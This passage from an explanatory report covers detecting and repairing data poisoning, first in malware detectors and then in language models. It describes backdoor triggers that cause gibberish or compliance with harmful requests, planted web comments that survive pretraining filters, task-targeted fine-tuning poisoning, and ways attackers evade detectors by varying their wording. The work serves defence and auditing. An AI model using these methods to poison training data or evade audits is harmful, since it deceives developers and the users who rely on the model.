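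### The retraining test

To confirm that the suspect records caused the failure, the developer can retrain the model without them. Recall might also change because of random variation between runs or because the training set is smaller. As a control, the developer therefore also needs to retrain with the same number of randomly chosen records removed from the same slice instead.

In the malware example, the suspects are the 100 files labeled "harmless". The auditor collects 20 new trusted test files from the family, because attribution may have picked records that happen to affect the original 20. The developer trains five models without the suspects and, as controls, five without 100 random records from the family. Every run uses a different seed, and each control uses a new random draw. The results below are invented.

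| Records removed | Files found out of 20, in each run | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 suspect records | 18, 19, 17, 19, 18 | 91% |
| 100 random records from the family | 5, 4, 6, 3, 5 | 23% |

The random draw should include both suspect and ordinary records. It will remove about 33 false labels and 67 true ones, which keeps α at about 0.5. If the control removed only correctly labelled records, α would rise to 1 and recall might fall, exaggerating the difference between the two groups.

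Every model trained without the suspects did better than every control. If it made no difference which records the developer removed, the probability of this would be

$$\frac{1}{\binom{10}{5}}=\frac{1}{252}\approx0.4\%$$

With only three runs of each kind, the probability would be 1 in 20, so the same pattern would be much weaker evidence. More runs reduce the uncertainty from training but not from the small test set. A recall of 91% on 20 files still has a standard error of about 6 points as an estimate of recall on the whole family.

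The auditor should also test the new models on harmless files that resemble the family. Removing records labelled "harmless" can make a detector flag more files even if every label was correct. If recall on the family and false alarms on similar harmless files both rise, some of the removed records were probably labelled correctly.

If recall stays low in both groups, the suspect records may not be the cause, or the training set may contain more poison that the auditor hasn't found. If recall recovers in both, the original model may have come from an unlucky training run. If it recovers only without the suspect records, the test shows those records caused the failure, but not that anyone added them on purpose.

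Shan and colleagues used a similar control in one experiment. Removing the poisoned records their method had missed lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08 points, while removing an equal number of randomly chosen poisoned records lowered it by 1.02 points. The missed records had therefore contributed little to the attack.

Ten full training runs may cost too much for a large model. The developer can instead restart each run from a version of the model saved before training on the suspect data, as *Probe-Based Data Attribution* did. This works only if the earlier training data did not contain the same poison.

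### Choosing a repair

Once the test has confirmed the cause, the developer can choose between four repairs.

| Repair | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the labels and retrain | Keeps useful records | Somebody must check every label |
| Remove the records and retrain | Needs no new labels | Leaves any poison nobody has found |
| Return to an earlier dataset | Removes unidentified poison added since then | Also loses newer honest records |
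| Machine unlearning | Avoids full retraining | May not remove the damage |

Relabelling is a good fix for label flipping because the poisoned files are often genuine members of the family. Correcting 100 false labels would give the detector 300 good training records instead of 200. Relabelling is a poor choice if the attacker fabricated the files, as in AVID's ransomware case, where some of the variants would not run.

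Returning to an earlier dataset makes sense when the developer knows roughly when the attack began but can't identify every poisoned record. The developer will then need to add new, trusted records for any malware families that have appeared since.

Machine unlearning changes a trained model to remove the influence of particular records. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes the ideal result as a model equivalent to one retrained without them. Even that model may still be affected by poison, because manipulated records may remain in the training data without the developer's knowledge (*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, 2026).

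Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer finds only some of the manipulated records in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. When 1% of the training data was manipulated, retraining without the identified records did not remove the harm, even if the developer had found 80% of the manipulated ones. But Selective Synaptic Dampening, an unlearning method that weakens the parameters that matter most to the records it is given, removed a backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned records were known. The poisoned records in a backdoor attack share a trigger, so a few of them may be enough to locate the parameters the rest affected.

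Later results are mixed. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved the dampening method, reducing its average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) found that existing unlearning methods failed against several types of poisoning, and concluded that unlearning currently offers limited benefit over retraining.

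Identifying every poisoned record doesn't guarantee that unlearning will work either. *MUBox* (2025) tested label flipping on CIFAR-10 and assumed that the developer had identified all the poisoned records. One unlearning method could no longer maintain the model's accuracy when the number of poisoned records rose from 2,500 to 5,000. *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that learn from graphs, such as links between users. It found that existing methods failed even when all the manipulated data was known, while its own method worked when only 5% was known.

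*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for developers who no longer have the training data. The method uses a small set of similarly corrupted examples to estimate how the corruption changed the model's parameters, then subtracts that change. It recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels and almost eliminated backdoors.

A simpler technique, gradient ascent, changes the model's parameters to raise its loss on known poisoned records. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) used it on models that summarise text, which took 30 to 40 minutes on one GPU for about 1,000 poisoned records. The program restored an earlier version of the model if its score on 500 clean examples fell below 95% of the original. Because this check uses an overall score, it could miss new damage to a small group.

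Retraining is therefore the safer choice for a poisoned natural group when the developer can afford it. After any repair, the auditor should rerun every slice test, including those the model passed before.

### Limiting damage to other groups

Some training methods can keep corruption in one group from spreading to others. Hu, Peale and Shen (2024), in *Multigroup Robustness*, define this property for models with two classes. Let p be the predictor trained on clean data S, and p′ the predictor trained on corrupted data S′. For every group C on a chosen list, the method must guarantee with high probability that

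$$\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[(p(x)-p'(x))\,\mathbf{1}(x\in C)\big]\Big|\le\frac{\big|Y_C-Y'_C\big|+N_C}{n}+\varepsilon$$

The left side is the change in the group's average prediction, multiplied by the group's share of the data. Y_C and Y′_C on the right side are the numbers of positive labels in the group before and after corruption. N_C is the number of records that the attacker added to or removed from the group, n is the number of clean records, and ε is a small allowance for error. If the attacker leaves the group's records unchanged, the right side reduces to ε.

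The guarantee protects the attacked group much less. Suppose an attacker adds 100 files labelled "harmless" to a family with 200 records in a training set of a million. The number of "malicious" labels stays the same, so the right side is 0.0001 plus ε. Because the family is 0.02% of the data, its average predicted probability of being malicious could fall by 50 percentage points. The guarantee is also weak for any group this small unless ε is well below 0.0002.

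Hu and colleagues achieve the property by adjusting an existing model's predictions. Their program uses the same training data to compare each group's average prediction with its average label. If the gap, weighted by the group's size, exceeds ε, the program shifts all the group's predictions slightly towards the average label. It repeats this until no group's weighted gap exceeds ε.

This procedure can't correct the predictions for the attacked family because it treats the false labels as true. Only 200 of the 300 files are labelled "malicious", so the adjustment moves the family's average prediction towards 67%, although every file is malicious. A correct group average can also hide individual errors that cancel out.

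In tests on US census data, Hu and colleagues changed the labels of white men and measured the effect on other groups. Ordinary models became more biased on those groups as the number of false labels grew, while the adjusted models stayed close to the correct averages and were similarly accurate. The adjustment also worked when they added mislabelled records of white men to harm predictions for white women.

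Kulkarni and colleagues found that false labels in one group can also harm similar groups. If the failing group's own records look sound, the auditor should therefore repeat the attribution and the retraining test on the records of the groups most similar to it.

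## Language models: slices by task, topic and source

A malware detector gives one of two answers, so an auditor can count its mistakes by checking them against correct labels. A language model writes free text, so many different responses to one request can be right, and a response can do what the user asked and still contain something an attacker planted, such as a false claim or praise for a product. Auditors can still work slice by slice, but they need other ways to define the slices and score the model on them.

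### What takes the place of labels and accuracy

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, it learns to follow instructions from a much smaller set of instruction-response records.

Nobody can read a pretraining corpus. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs 20 tokens of text per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens. That is very roughly 200 billion words, which would take one person about 13 million hours at 250 words a minute. Auditors therefore have to pick parts of the corpus to check, and they can define slices in at least four ways:

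| Slice | Example | How the auditor can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarising a dialogue | Run the model on many prompts for that task | The attacker may pick a task that is not on the list |
| Topic | Questions about one drug | Check the answers against trusted facts | There are more topics than anyone can list |
| Language | Requests in Welsh | Ask the same questions in each language | Needs trusted speakers of every language |
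| Source | Web pages with open comment sections | Check the text, and find the topics that depend on it | Describes the training data, not what users ask |

To test data by source, an auditor has to find out which topics rely on text that outsiders can change. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for medicine in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, sorting the parts of the Pile, an open pretraining corpus, into "stable" and "vulnerable" sources. They classed PubMed, a US government library of medical research, as stable, and general web pages, GitHub and Stack Exchange as vulnerable. They also classed Wikipedia as stable because its editors remove most vandalism, though they acknowledge the snapshot attack that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated. PubMed supplied most of the corpus's mentions of medical concepts, but web pages supplied a significant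 share.

They also counted how often each medical concept appears. Depression, stroke and blood pressure were among the most common, and the names of particular drugs were among the rarest. The difference matters because the effect of an attacker's documents depends on how many honest ones cover the same topic. Adding 1,000 false documents about stroke gives a poisoning rate (α) of 0.01 if 100,000 honest documents discuss it, but adding 1,000 about a drug gives a rate of 2 if only 500 honest documents do.

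Developers mostly score language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark score is an average, so it hides small groups just as overall accuracy does. MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, has 1,273 test questions in English, and many drugs will not appear in them at all. If five of the questions concern one drug, a model that gets all five wrong after poisoning loses at most 0.4 points. That loss is smaller than the standard error of the score, which is about 1.4 points for a model that answers half the questions correctly.

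Benchmarks also measure whether answers are right, but an attacker may have changed something else. A model that recommends one company's product in every cooking recipe can still write good recipes. To measure this kind of attack, auditors need the attack success rate, which is the share of responses to targeted inputs that show the behaviour the attacker wanted. They can calculate it only after finding the planted behaviour.

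### Backdoors from 250 documents

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, so poisoning a larger model, which trains on more text, would take more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. The documents planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

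The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when a text is an improbable sequence of tokens. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had become noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack did not succeed.

The number of documents mattered far more than their share of the corpus. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset the extra clean text.

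They found the same pattern in two smaller experiments. In one, they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. In both, the number of poisoned examples largely determined the success rate, and the models behaved normally without the trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but the speed varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed in, and three tests were too few to explain why.

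These results show that the untrusted share of a corpus is a poor guide to risk. If only 0.001% of a 260-billion-token corpus came from unverified sources, that would still be 2.6 million tokens, about six times as many as the 250 documents contained.

But the study doesn't show that 250 documents could change what a model says about an ordinary topic. Almost no other training text contains an unusual trigger phrase, whereas false documents about stroke would compete with many true ones. The models were also much smaller than the largest in use today, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. Slicing by task or topic would not have revealed these backdoors, because ordinary test prompts don't contain the trigger.

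### False medical claims and unchanged benchmark scores

The attack Alber and colleagues studied needs no trigger, so it is closer to an attack on a natural group. They chose sets of medical concepts and trained models on text that included false articles about those concepts. Their main experiment compared one clean model with six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 31.4 billion tokens. False articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training text. They also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens.

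To measure harm, the researchers gave each model the beginning of a sentence about a concept's symptoms, risks, treatment or diagnosis, and let it continue. People then reviewed hundreds of the passages the models wrote. For comparison, the researchers also ran two general language tests and five medical tests of 265 to 4,183 questions each.

A later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports that harmful completions increased by 4.8% when false articles made up 0.001% of the training data, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change. In the longest training runs, 0.001% would be about a million tokens, or about 1,700 articles of the average length in the study. The review does not specify whether 4.8% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If 20% of a clean model's passages were harmful, the poisoned model's figure would be about 21% with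 a relative increase and 24.8% with a percentage-point rise.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes from such findings that benchmark performance alone cannot be a primary safety signal. This is sound advice, but the unchanged scores are weaker evidence for it than they may seem. A model with 1.3 billion parameters and this little training probably does little better than guessing on medical exam questions, so its scores had little room to fall. The study does not show how far a stronger model's scores would drop.

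A test divided by topic could have found the poison, because the harm appeared as soon as people read what the models wrote about the affected concepts. But the researchers knew which concepts to ask about. An auditor would have to cover many more, and would need trusted medical knowledge to judge the answers.

Alber and colleagues built an automatic check for harmful medical responses. It extracts claims of the form "this drug treats that disease" from a response and looks them up in a database of 416,302 known medical relationships. If the database doesn't support the claims, the check treats the response as potentially harmful. According to the same review, it found 91.9% of harmful responses, with an F1 score of 85.7%.

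They designed it to screen a model's responses in use, but an auditor could also run it on thousands of responses and count unsupported claims by topic. A drug with far more of them than similar drugs would deserve a closer look. The check is limited because the database covers only 21,706 concepts and may lack recent true findings. The auditor also needs to know where the database came from. Its compilers extracted the relationships from PubMed, one of the sources that Alber and colleagues considered stable.

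### How much planted web text survives filtering

Poisoned documents have no effect unless they reach the training data, and developers discard most of the web pages they collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026) estimates how much text would remain if an attacker planted it in comments on other people's websites. The researchers examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and replaced real comments with planted ones in copies of the pages. They then ran the pages through the open software used to prepare Dolma 3, a public training corpus.

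| Step | Share that remains |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% of all pages |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes an English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes a quality filter | 47.1% |

Each percentage is a share of what the previous step kept, so about 0.13% of all pages would end up in the corpus with a planted comment. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%). To get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages.

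The filters barely distinguished planted comments from real ones. Among pages whose comments survived text extraction, 5.5% of those with planted comments passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% of those with ordinary comments. Text in online advertisements never reached the corpus, because it is not part of the page that the crawler saves. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In the study, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the false claims.

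The true share could be lower, because some websites block automated comments in ways that a saved page does not show. The estimate also comes from one set of filters, which discards non-English text, so a developer training a model in another language would have to measure survival separately.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* also tested whether such comments change a model. It trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.001% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After both models were fine-tuned on clean instructions, the figures fell to 53.6% and 51.3%.

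The smaller models retained more of the bias after fine-tuning. At a poisoning level of 0.1%, fine-tuning reduced the effect from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. The 2.6-point effect is too small to interpret with confidence because it corresponds to only one or two of the 60 test pairs, 20 for each of three pairs of companies.

An auditor should therefore test the pretrained model as well as the fine-tuned one when both are available. If the developer releases the pretrained model, anyone who downloads it gets the stronger bias, and their own fine-tuning may remove less of it than the developer's did.

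The study recommends several checks that amount to slicing the corpus by source and date. Developers could process comments separately from a page's main text, flag pages that accept anonymous posts, and compare successive crawls of a page to see which text is new. An auditor could also divide these slices by topic. If most of the text about a medicine comes from recent comments on pages that anyone can edit, the model's answers about that medicine should be among the first to test.

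Filtering cannot replace such tests. The best filter tried in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) reached an F1 score of only 0.378 on poisoned fine-tuning records, and the poison in *Phantom Transfer* survived all 11 data-level defences tested.

### Poisoning a single task

Fine-tuning records are often grouped by task, so an attacker can easily choose one task to poison. PoisonForge, the 2026 benchmark whose poisoned models scored almost the same as the originals on general tests, covers attacks of this kind. The attacker adds records for one task, such as writing short verses, and plants content in every response. The content might be a particular country, or any member of a category, such as a country in Central America. The attack needs no trigger, because the model learns to add the content whenever someone asks for that task.

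In October 2026, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, who were part of the PoisonForge team, published *Localize-and-Detect*, which describes a method for finding such attacks. They tested it mainly on 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The attacks targeted short verses, long narratives or conversational replies. They planted an animal, place, name or year, as a fixed item, a category or a whole sentence. The training data for each model contained 1,000 clean records covering 20 other tasks, plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned records.

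The clean data contained no records for the targeted task, so everything the model learned about it in fine-tuning came from the attacker. The results may not carry over to tasks with many clean records. The attacks by Jagielski and colleagues, by contrast, mixed false labels with true ones.

Sun and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses to the targeted task. By this standard, 53 of the 108 attacks succeeded. In the median attack, the content appeared in 59% of responses to the targeted task, but in a typical model it appeared in only about 1% of responses to other tasks. The average over all 141 tasks they tested would therefore be about 1.4%, which is easy to overlook.

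Scoring the quality of responses wouldn't have reliably revealed the poisoning either. Sun and colleagues had language models rate responses from 0 to 2 and compared 18 poisoned models with clean models trained on the same instructions. They told the judges to ignore an unexpected name unless it interfered with the task. By the main judge's ratings, the median difference on verses was only 0.04 points, and the poisoned models scored 0.63 points higher on long narratives. They scored clearly lower only on conversational replies, where the difference was 0.37 points.

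### How Localize-and-Detect works

The auditor needs the fine-tuned model, the base model it started from, and a list of tasks with up to 30 prompts each. Access to the models' parameters or the training records is not necessary. The list in the main experiments had 141 tasks and 4,229 prompts. The method has two stages, and the first looks for tasks on which fine-tuning has changed the model most:

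1. For each prompt, the base model writes a continuation of up to 64 tokens.
2. Both models read the same prompt and continuation. At every position, the program records the probabilities that each model gives to possible next tokens.
3. The program measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities, averages it over each task, and selects the three tasks with the largest averages.

The measure of difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If p and q are the probabilities from the two models and m is their average, then

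$$D(p,q)=\frac12\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{m(v)}+\frac12\sum_v q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{m(v)}$$

where the sums cover every possible next token v. The divergence is 0 when the models agree exactly and 0.69 when they have no likely token in common. Suppose the base model gives two words a probability of 50% each, and the fine-tuned model gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence at that position is about 0.10.

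A large divergence isn't proof of poison, because harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions. The second stage therefore examines what the models write:

1. Each model produces up to 90 responses for each of the three tasks.
2. The program looks for strings of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses but never appear in the base model's. A string counts only if it includes a meaningful word that is absent from the base model's responses and was not in the prompt.
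3. If one string appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses to a task, the program reports the model as poisoned. If several tasks qualify, it names the one with the highest share.

For one poisoned model, the program found "guatemala" in 87% of the verses, which was exactly what the attacker had planted.

### What it found and missed

| Result | All 108 attacks | 53 successful attacks |
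|---|---|---|
| Targeted task among the top three | 73 | 49 |
| Content detected when the auditor is given the right task | 64 | 49 |
| Complete method names the right task | 56 | 45 |

Of the other 52 poisoned models, 51 passed as clean and one was flagged for the wrong task. Most misses involved weak attacks. A clean result means only that no single new string dominated the responses to the three selected tasks. An attack that affects 40% of responses would usually pass, though it could still reach many users.

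Both stages were necessary because the targeted task ranked first for only 12 models. For the other 96, one of two harmless question-writing tasks ranked first, and both tasks also ranked highly in clean models.

The program flagged one of 30 clean models. That model had learned to write "make sure" in its dialogue summaries. With only 30 models, the true false-alarm rate could be between about 0.1% and 17%. It could be higher than this test suggests, because Sun and colleagues added two of the rules after examining false alarms on their clean models. The finished method flagged none of the six clean models they trained later.

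The method identified the right task for 61 of 108 versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B model. For 20 others it identified the wrong task, which in 19 cases was the same harmless dialogue-summarising task.

Some of the misses occur because the program searches for repeated strings. When the planted content can be any member of a category, different responses contain different words. An attacker can also exploit this weakness by varying the wording, as one earlier test attack did without being detected. In another case, the program ignored the word "Birds", which appeared in 92% of a poisoned model's verses, because the base model also wrote about birds.

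Giving the auditor more access to the model didn't help much. Comparing the models' internal representations put the targeted task in the top three for only 25 to 29 models, while using the output probabilities did so for 73. Sun and colleagues also ran a published backdoor scanner on 18 of the poisoned models, and it flagged none. The scanner searches for trigger phrases, which these attacks didn't use. An audit report that mentions only a backdoor scan therefore offers no assurance about poisoned tasks.

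One audit took between 0.2 and 0.55 GPU-hours with the base model's responses already stored, or about 2.7 without them.

### How the choice of tasks changes the result

The shortlist prevents false alarms and saves computing time. When Sun and colleagues ran the second stage on all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, compared with one when they used the shortlist. It also flagged 106 of the 108 poisoned models, but named the right task for only 16. Testing every task took about 31 times as much GPU time as the complete method with the shortlist.

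In 20 of the 21 clean models that were falsely flagged, the highest score came from the same dialogue-summarising task, which was part of the harmless training data. The models had learned a new habit on that task, so chance alone doesn't explain the false alarms. Retesting with new responses usually clears a malware family flagged by chance, but it would probably flag these models again. Dropping the task from the list would still leave nine or ten of the 30 clean models flagged.

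A better baseline would help more than a stricter threshold. The base model has not learned any of the fine-tuning tasks, so every habit the fine-tuned model learned from clean records looks new. A clean model fine-tuned on the same tasks would share those habits. When Sun and colleagues used such models as the reference for internal representations, the targeted task ranked in the top three for all 108 poisoned models. Outside auditors seldom have such a clean model. A developer can instead search the training records for the repeated string and see who contributed it. If "make sure" comes from a trusted contributor's summaries, the alarm is probably false.

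Leaving tasks out carries the opposite risk, because an auditor can't rely on related tasks to reveal an attack on a missing one. When the researchers removed the targeted task from the list, 100 of the 108 poisoned models passed as clean. For the other eight, the program flagged the wrong task but found at least part of the planted content, or a member of the planted category, because the attack had spread to similar tasks. Such spread was common for verses, where 16 of 36 models also produced the content in at least 60% of responses to some other task. For conversational replies, only one of 36 did.

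The auditor should therefore start with a broad list of tasks and use a quick ranking to decide which to examine closely. The list should include every task in the fine-tuning data, the tasks users request most often, and those an attacker would have reason to target. If the training records are available, the auditor can group them by instruction to find tasks that nobody listed, including any whose records all came from a single contributor.

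The number of tasks to examine depends on how many the training data covers. Sun and colleagues retrained 12 of the poisoned models with the same 30 poisoned records, but with clean records from 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20. The attacks mostly still worked, but the targeted task ranked lower because of the added tasks.

| Clean training tasks | Tasks examined | Right task named | Wrong task named | Passed as clean |
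|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 20 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 40 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 40 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 100 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

With 100 training tasks, an auditor who examined only three would have missed nearly every attack. With 20 training tasks, examining ten led to five wrong reports and flagged one of three clean models. No single number of examined tasks worked best throughout, so an auditor should ask the developer how many tasks the fine-tuning data contained. An audit report should state how many tasks the auditor examined and how the auditor used the ranking to select them.

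The wording of the prompts also affects the results. The main tests used the same instructions as the training records, which an outside auditor may not know. When Sun and colleagues paraphrased the instructions, the method identified the right task for 34 of the 108 models, compared with 55 for the original wording in the same run. The paraphrases also reduced the median attack success rate from 59% to 47%. An auditor should write several versions of each instruction, including some that match the training data if possible.

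The ranking can also work for topics. Sun and colleagues tried it on eight models that other researchers had altered to misbehave when asked about a particular concept, such as physics. For seven of the models, prompts about the affected concept ranked in the top three of 33 groups. The other researchers had edited the models directly rather than poisoning their training data, so the result is only indirect evidence about poisoned topics.

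Localize-and-Detect is a poor fit for the poisoning that Alber and colleagues studied. A false claim about a drug may appear in different words each time, so no single string would reach 60%. If the false articles were in the pretraining text, the base model would repeat the same claim, and comparing it with the fine-tuned model would show no difference. To find poison from pretraining, the auditor needs trusted facts about each topic or an earlier model pretrained without the suspect source.

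## What developers check in practice, and what rules ask of them

The available surveys and interviews only partly support the common complaint that developers watch overall scores and neglect unusual subsets. Most covered attacks in general rather than scoring models separately for each group, and their samples are small.

### What practitioners report

Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. Ten named poisoning as the attack that would affect them most, while two named adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a finished model). Yet 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem.

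Those interviews are dated because they took place before companies began building products on large language models. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) later surveyed 139 practitioners and found that some had encountered poisoning in practice. Respondents who thought an attack irrelevant often said that their application or the way they deployed it made the attack infeasible. That can be a sound reason for a company that collects and labels all its own data, but it is a poor one for a company that downloads shared datasets or retrains on user feedback.

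A successor, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), adds little. The team surveyed 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a conference in 2023, and report that people with a background in security worried more about attacks on machine learning. But they ran six tests, and the two for security gave p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, both above the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.05/6, or about 0.008. Their summary of earlier research is more useful. One team questioned 72 practitioners and found low awareness of security threats, because functionality came first. Another interviewed 21 and found that few had been exposed to attacks on machine learning or to the tools for studying them.

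Research on how developers evaluate models has the same weakness. *Zeno* (2023) drew on interviews with 18 practitioners recruited through social media, company contacts and referrals. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) drew on interviews with 19 people who build products on existing language models, including four designers and two marketing professionals. Such interviews can uncover problems, but samples this small, recruited this way, cannot show what share of developers test by group. The 2026 participants also adapt models that other companies trained, so most of them probably could not inspect the training records.

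The best evidence of what developers check comes from what they publish. The ZenoHub projects that Yang and colleagues examined did use slices, mostly ones that were easy to compute. So some developers do look at subsets, but not necessarily the ones an attacker would choose. ZenoHub's users are probably more interested in slicing than most developers, so others may do less of it.

Developers may fail to test even an obvious combination of attributes, or fail to fix the errors they find. The Gender Shades study, which *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) cites as the most notable of its kind, tested three gender classifiers that were already on sale. All three had higher error rates for women with darker skin than for women overall or darker-skinned people overall.

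### What system cards can show

A system card is the report a laboratory publishes with a new model. Some cards give results by slice. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, lists scores on a general knowledge test separately for more than ten languages. A reader could use that table to notice a sharp drop in one language's score, but not false answers about one drug. The card is more than a year old, and later ones may go further.

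Reviewers should look in a current card for scores on separate topics or tasks, with the number of examples behind each, and for an account of how the laboratory checked its training data for poisoned records. A general statement that the laboratory filtered the data doesn't show that it checked for poisoning, because developers also filter for quality, duplicates and offensive text. If a card doesn't mention poisoning, the laboratory may have checked without reporting it, so the reviewer has to ask.

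### Why group tests get skipped

Developers often have no labels that identify the group, or too few examples of it. Herlihy and colleagues note that small samples greatly limit how much evaluators consider combinations of attributes. Collecting more examples takes a lot of work, and labelling for 200 malware families was estimated to take 5,000 hours.

One organisation told Kumar and colleagues that it bought machine learning as a service and expected the supplier to provide robust algorithms. But the supplier may not know which groups matter to the customer.

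Targets based on a single score also discourage testing each group separately. In the filter test on celebrity photographs by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, a team rewarded for overall accuracy would have chosen the version that did much worse on the weakest group. It is unknown how often such targets drive real decisions.

Privacy law is an obstacle when the groups are made up of people. EU law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. The EU AI Act now has an exception for finding and correcting bias, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. A developer of a high-risk system may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The developer must also restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, delete it once the bias has been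 corrected or the retention period ends, and record why using the data was necessary.

Under these conditions, an outside auditor may be unable to receive the sensitive labels, so the developer may have to run the auditor's code and return only counts. Deleting the labels also makes it harder to repeat the test after the next retraining. It is unclear whether searching for poisoned data counts as bias detection, though if an attack made a medical model fail on one ethnic group, it would be hard to call the result anything but bias. Age and sex are not special categories, and malware families are not personal data, so privacy law explains only some of the missing tests.

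### Advice and binding duties

Three official texts matter most here. Two are advisory: NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), and *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with partners including the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The third, the EU AI Act, is law, but the duties below cover only systems that it classes as high-risk and don't apply yet.

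| Text | Status | Results by group | Provenance records | Poisoning checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary | Not among its defences against targeted poisoning | Recommended | Recommended |
| NSA guidance | Voluntary | Not recommended | Recommended in detail | Recommended |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Requires a check of the data for bias, but no scores | Must cover the origin of the data | Not mentioned by name |
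| AI Act, Article 15 | Same dates | Not required | Not required | Required "where appropriate" |
| AI Act, Annex IV | Same dates | Accuracy for specific groups of people | Description of where training data came from | Description of cybersecurity measures |

Vassilev and colleagues state that their document is not legally binding. They class subpopulation attacks as targeted poisoning, which they call "notoriously challenging to defend against", and cite the impossibility proof by Jagielski and colleagues. They suggest access controls, data sanitisation and validation, and records that establish where a dataset came from and that nobody has changed it. They also mention differential privacy, which limits how much any one training record can affect the model. It can lower accuracy, and its protection weakens as an attacker adds more records.

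The NSA guidance is more practical. It recommends keeping a signed log of data changes in which old entries can't be altered, checking the fingerprint of every download, and running anomaly detection before training. It also recommends regular audits of the training data, but as a remedy for statistical bias, not poisoning. It acknowledges that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale data.

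Parts of this advice work poorly against an attack on one group unless the developer applies them slice by slice. The guidance suggests that slow changes in performance usually indicate data drift and abrupt ones an attack. In the earlier malware example, only recall on the attacked family changed abruptly, while overall accuracy barely moved.

The guidance also recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned records. If a family has 200 clean records and 100 poisoned ones, adding a million records of other files leaves the family's poisoning rate (α) at 0.5. Adding 200 clean records of that family would halve it.

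A third recommendation is to ask suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data. This is a weak assurance because a supplier that never looked for compromised data could sign truthfully, so the customer should ask what the supplier checked.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

Article 10 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to have procedures for managing their training, validation and test data. These must cover where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, and whether it contains biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The data must be as free of errors as possible. Planted false labels are errors, so a developer who ignored them would have trouble showing compliance, even though the article doesn't mention attackers.

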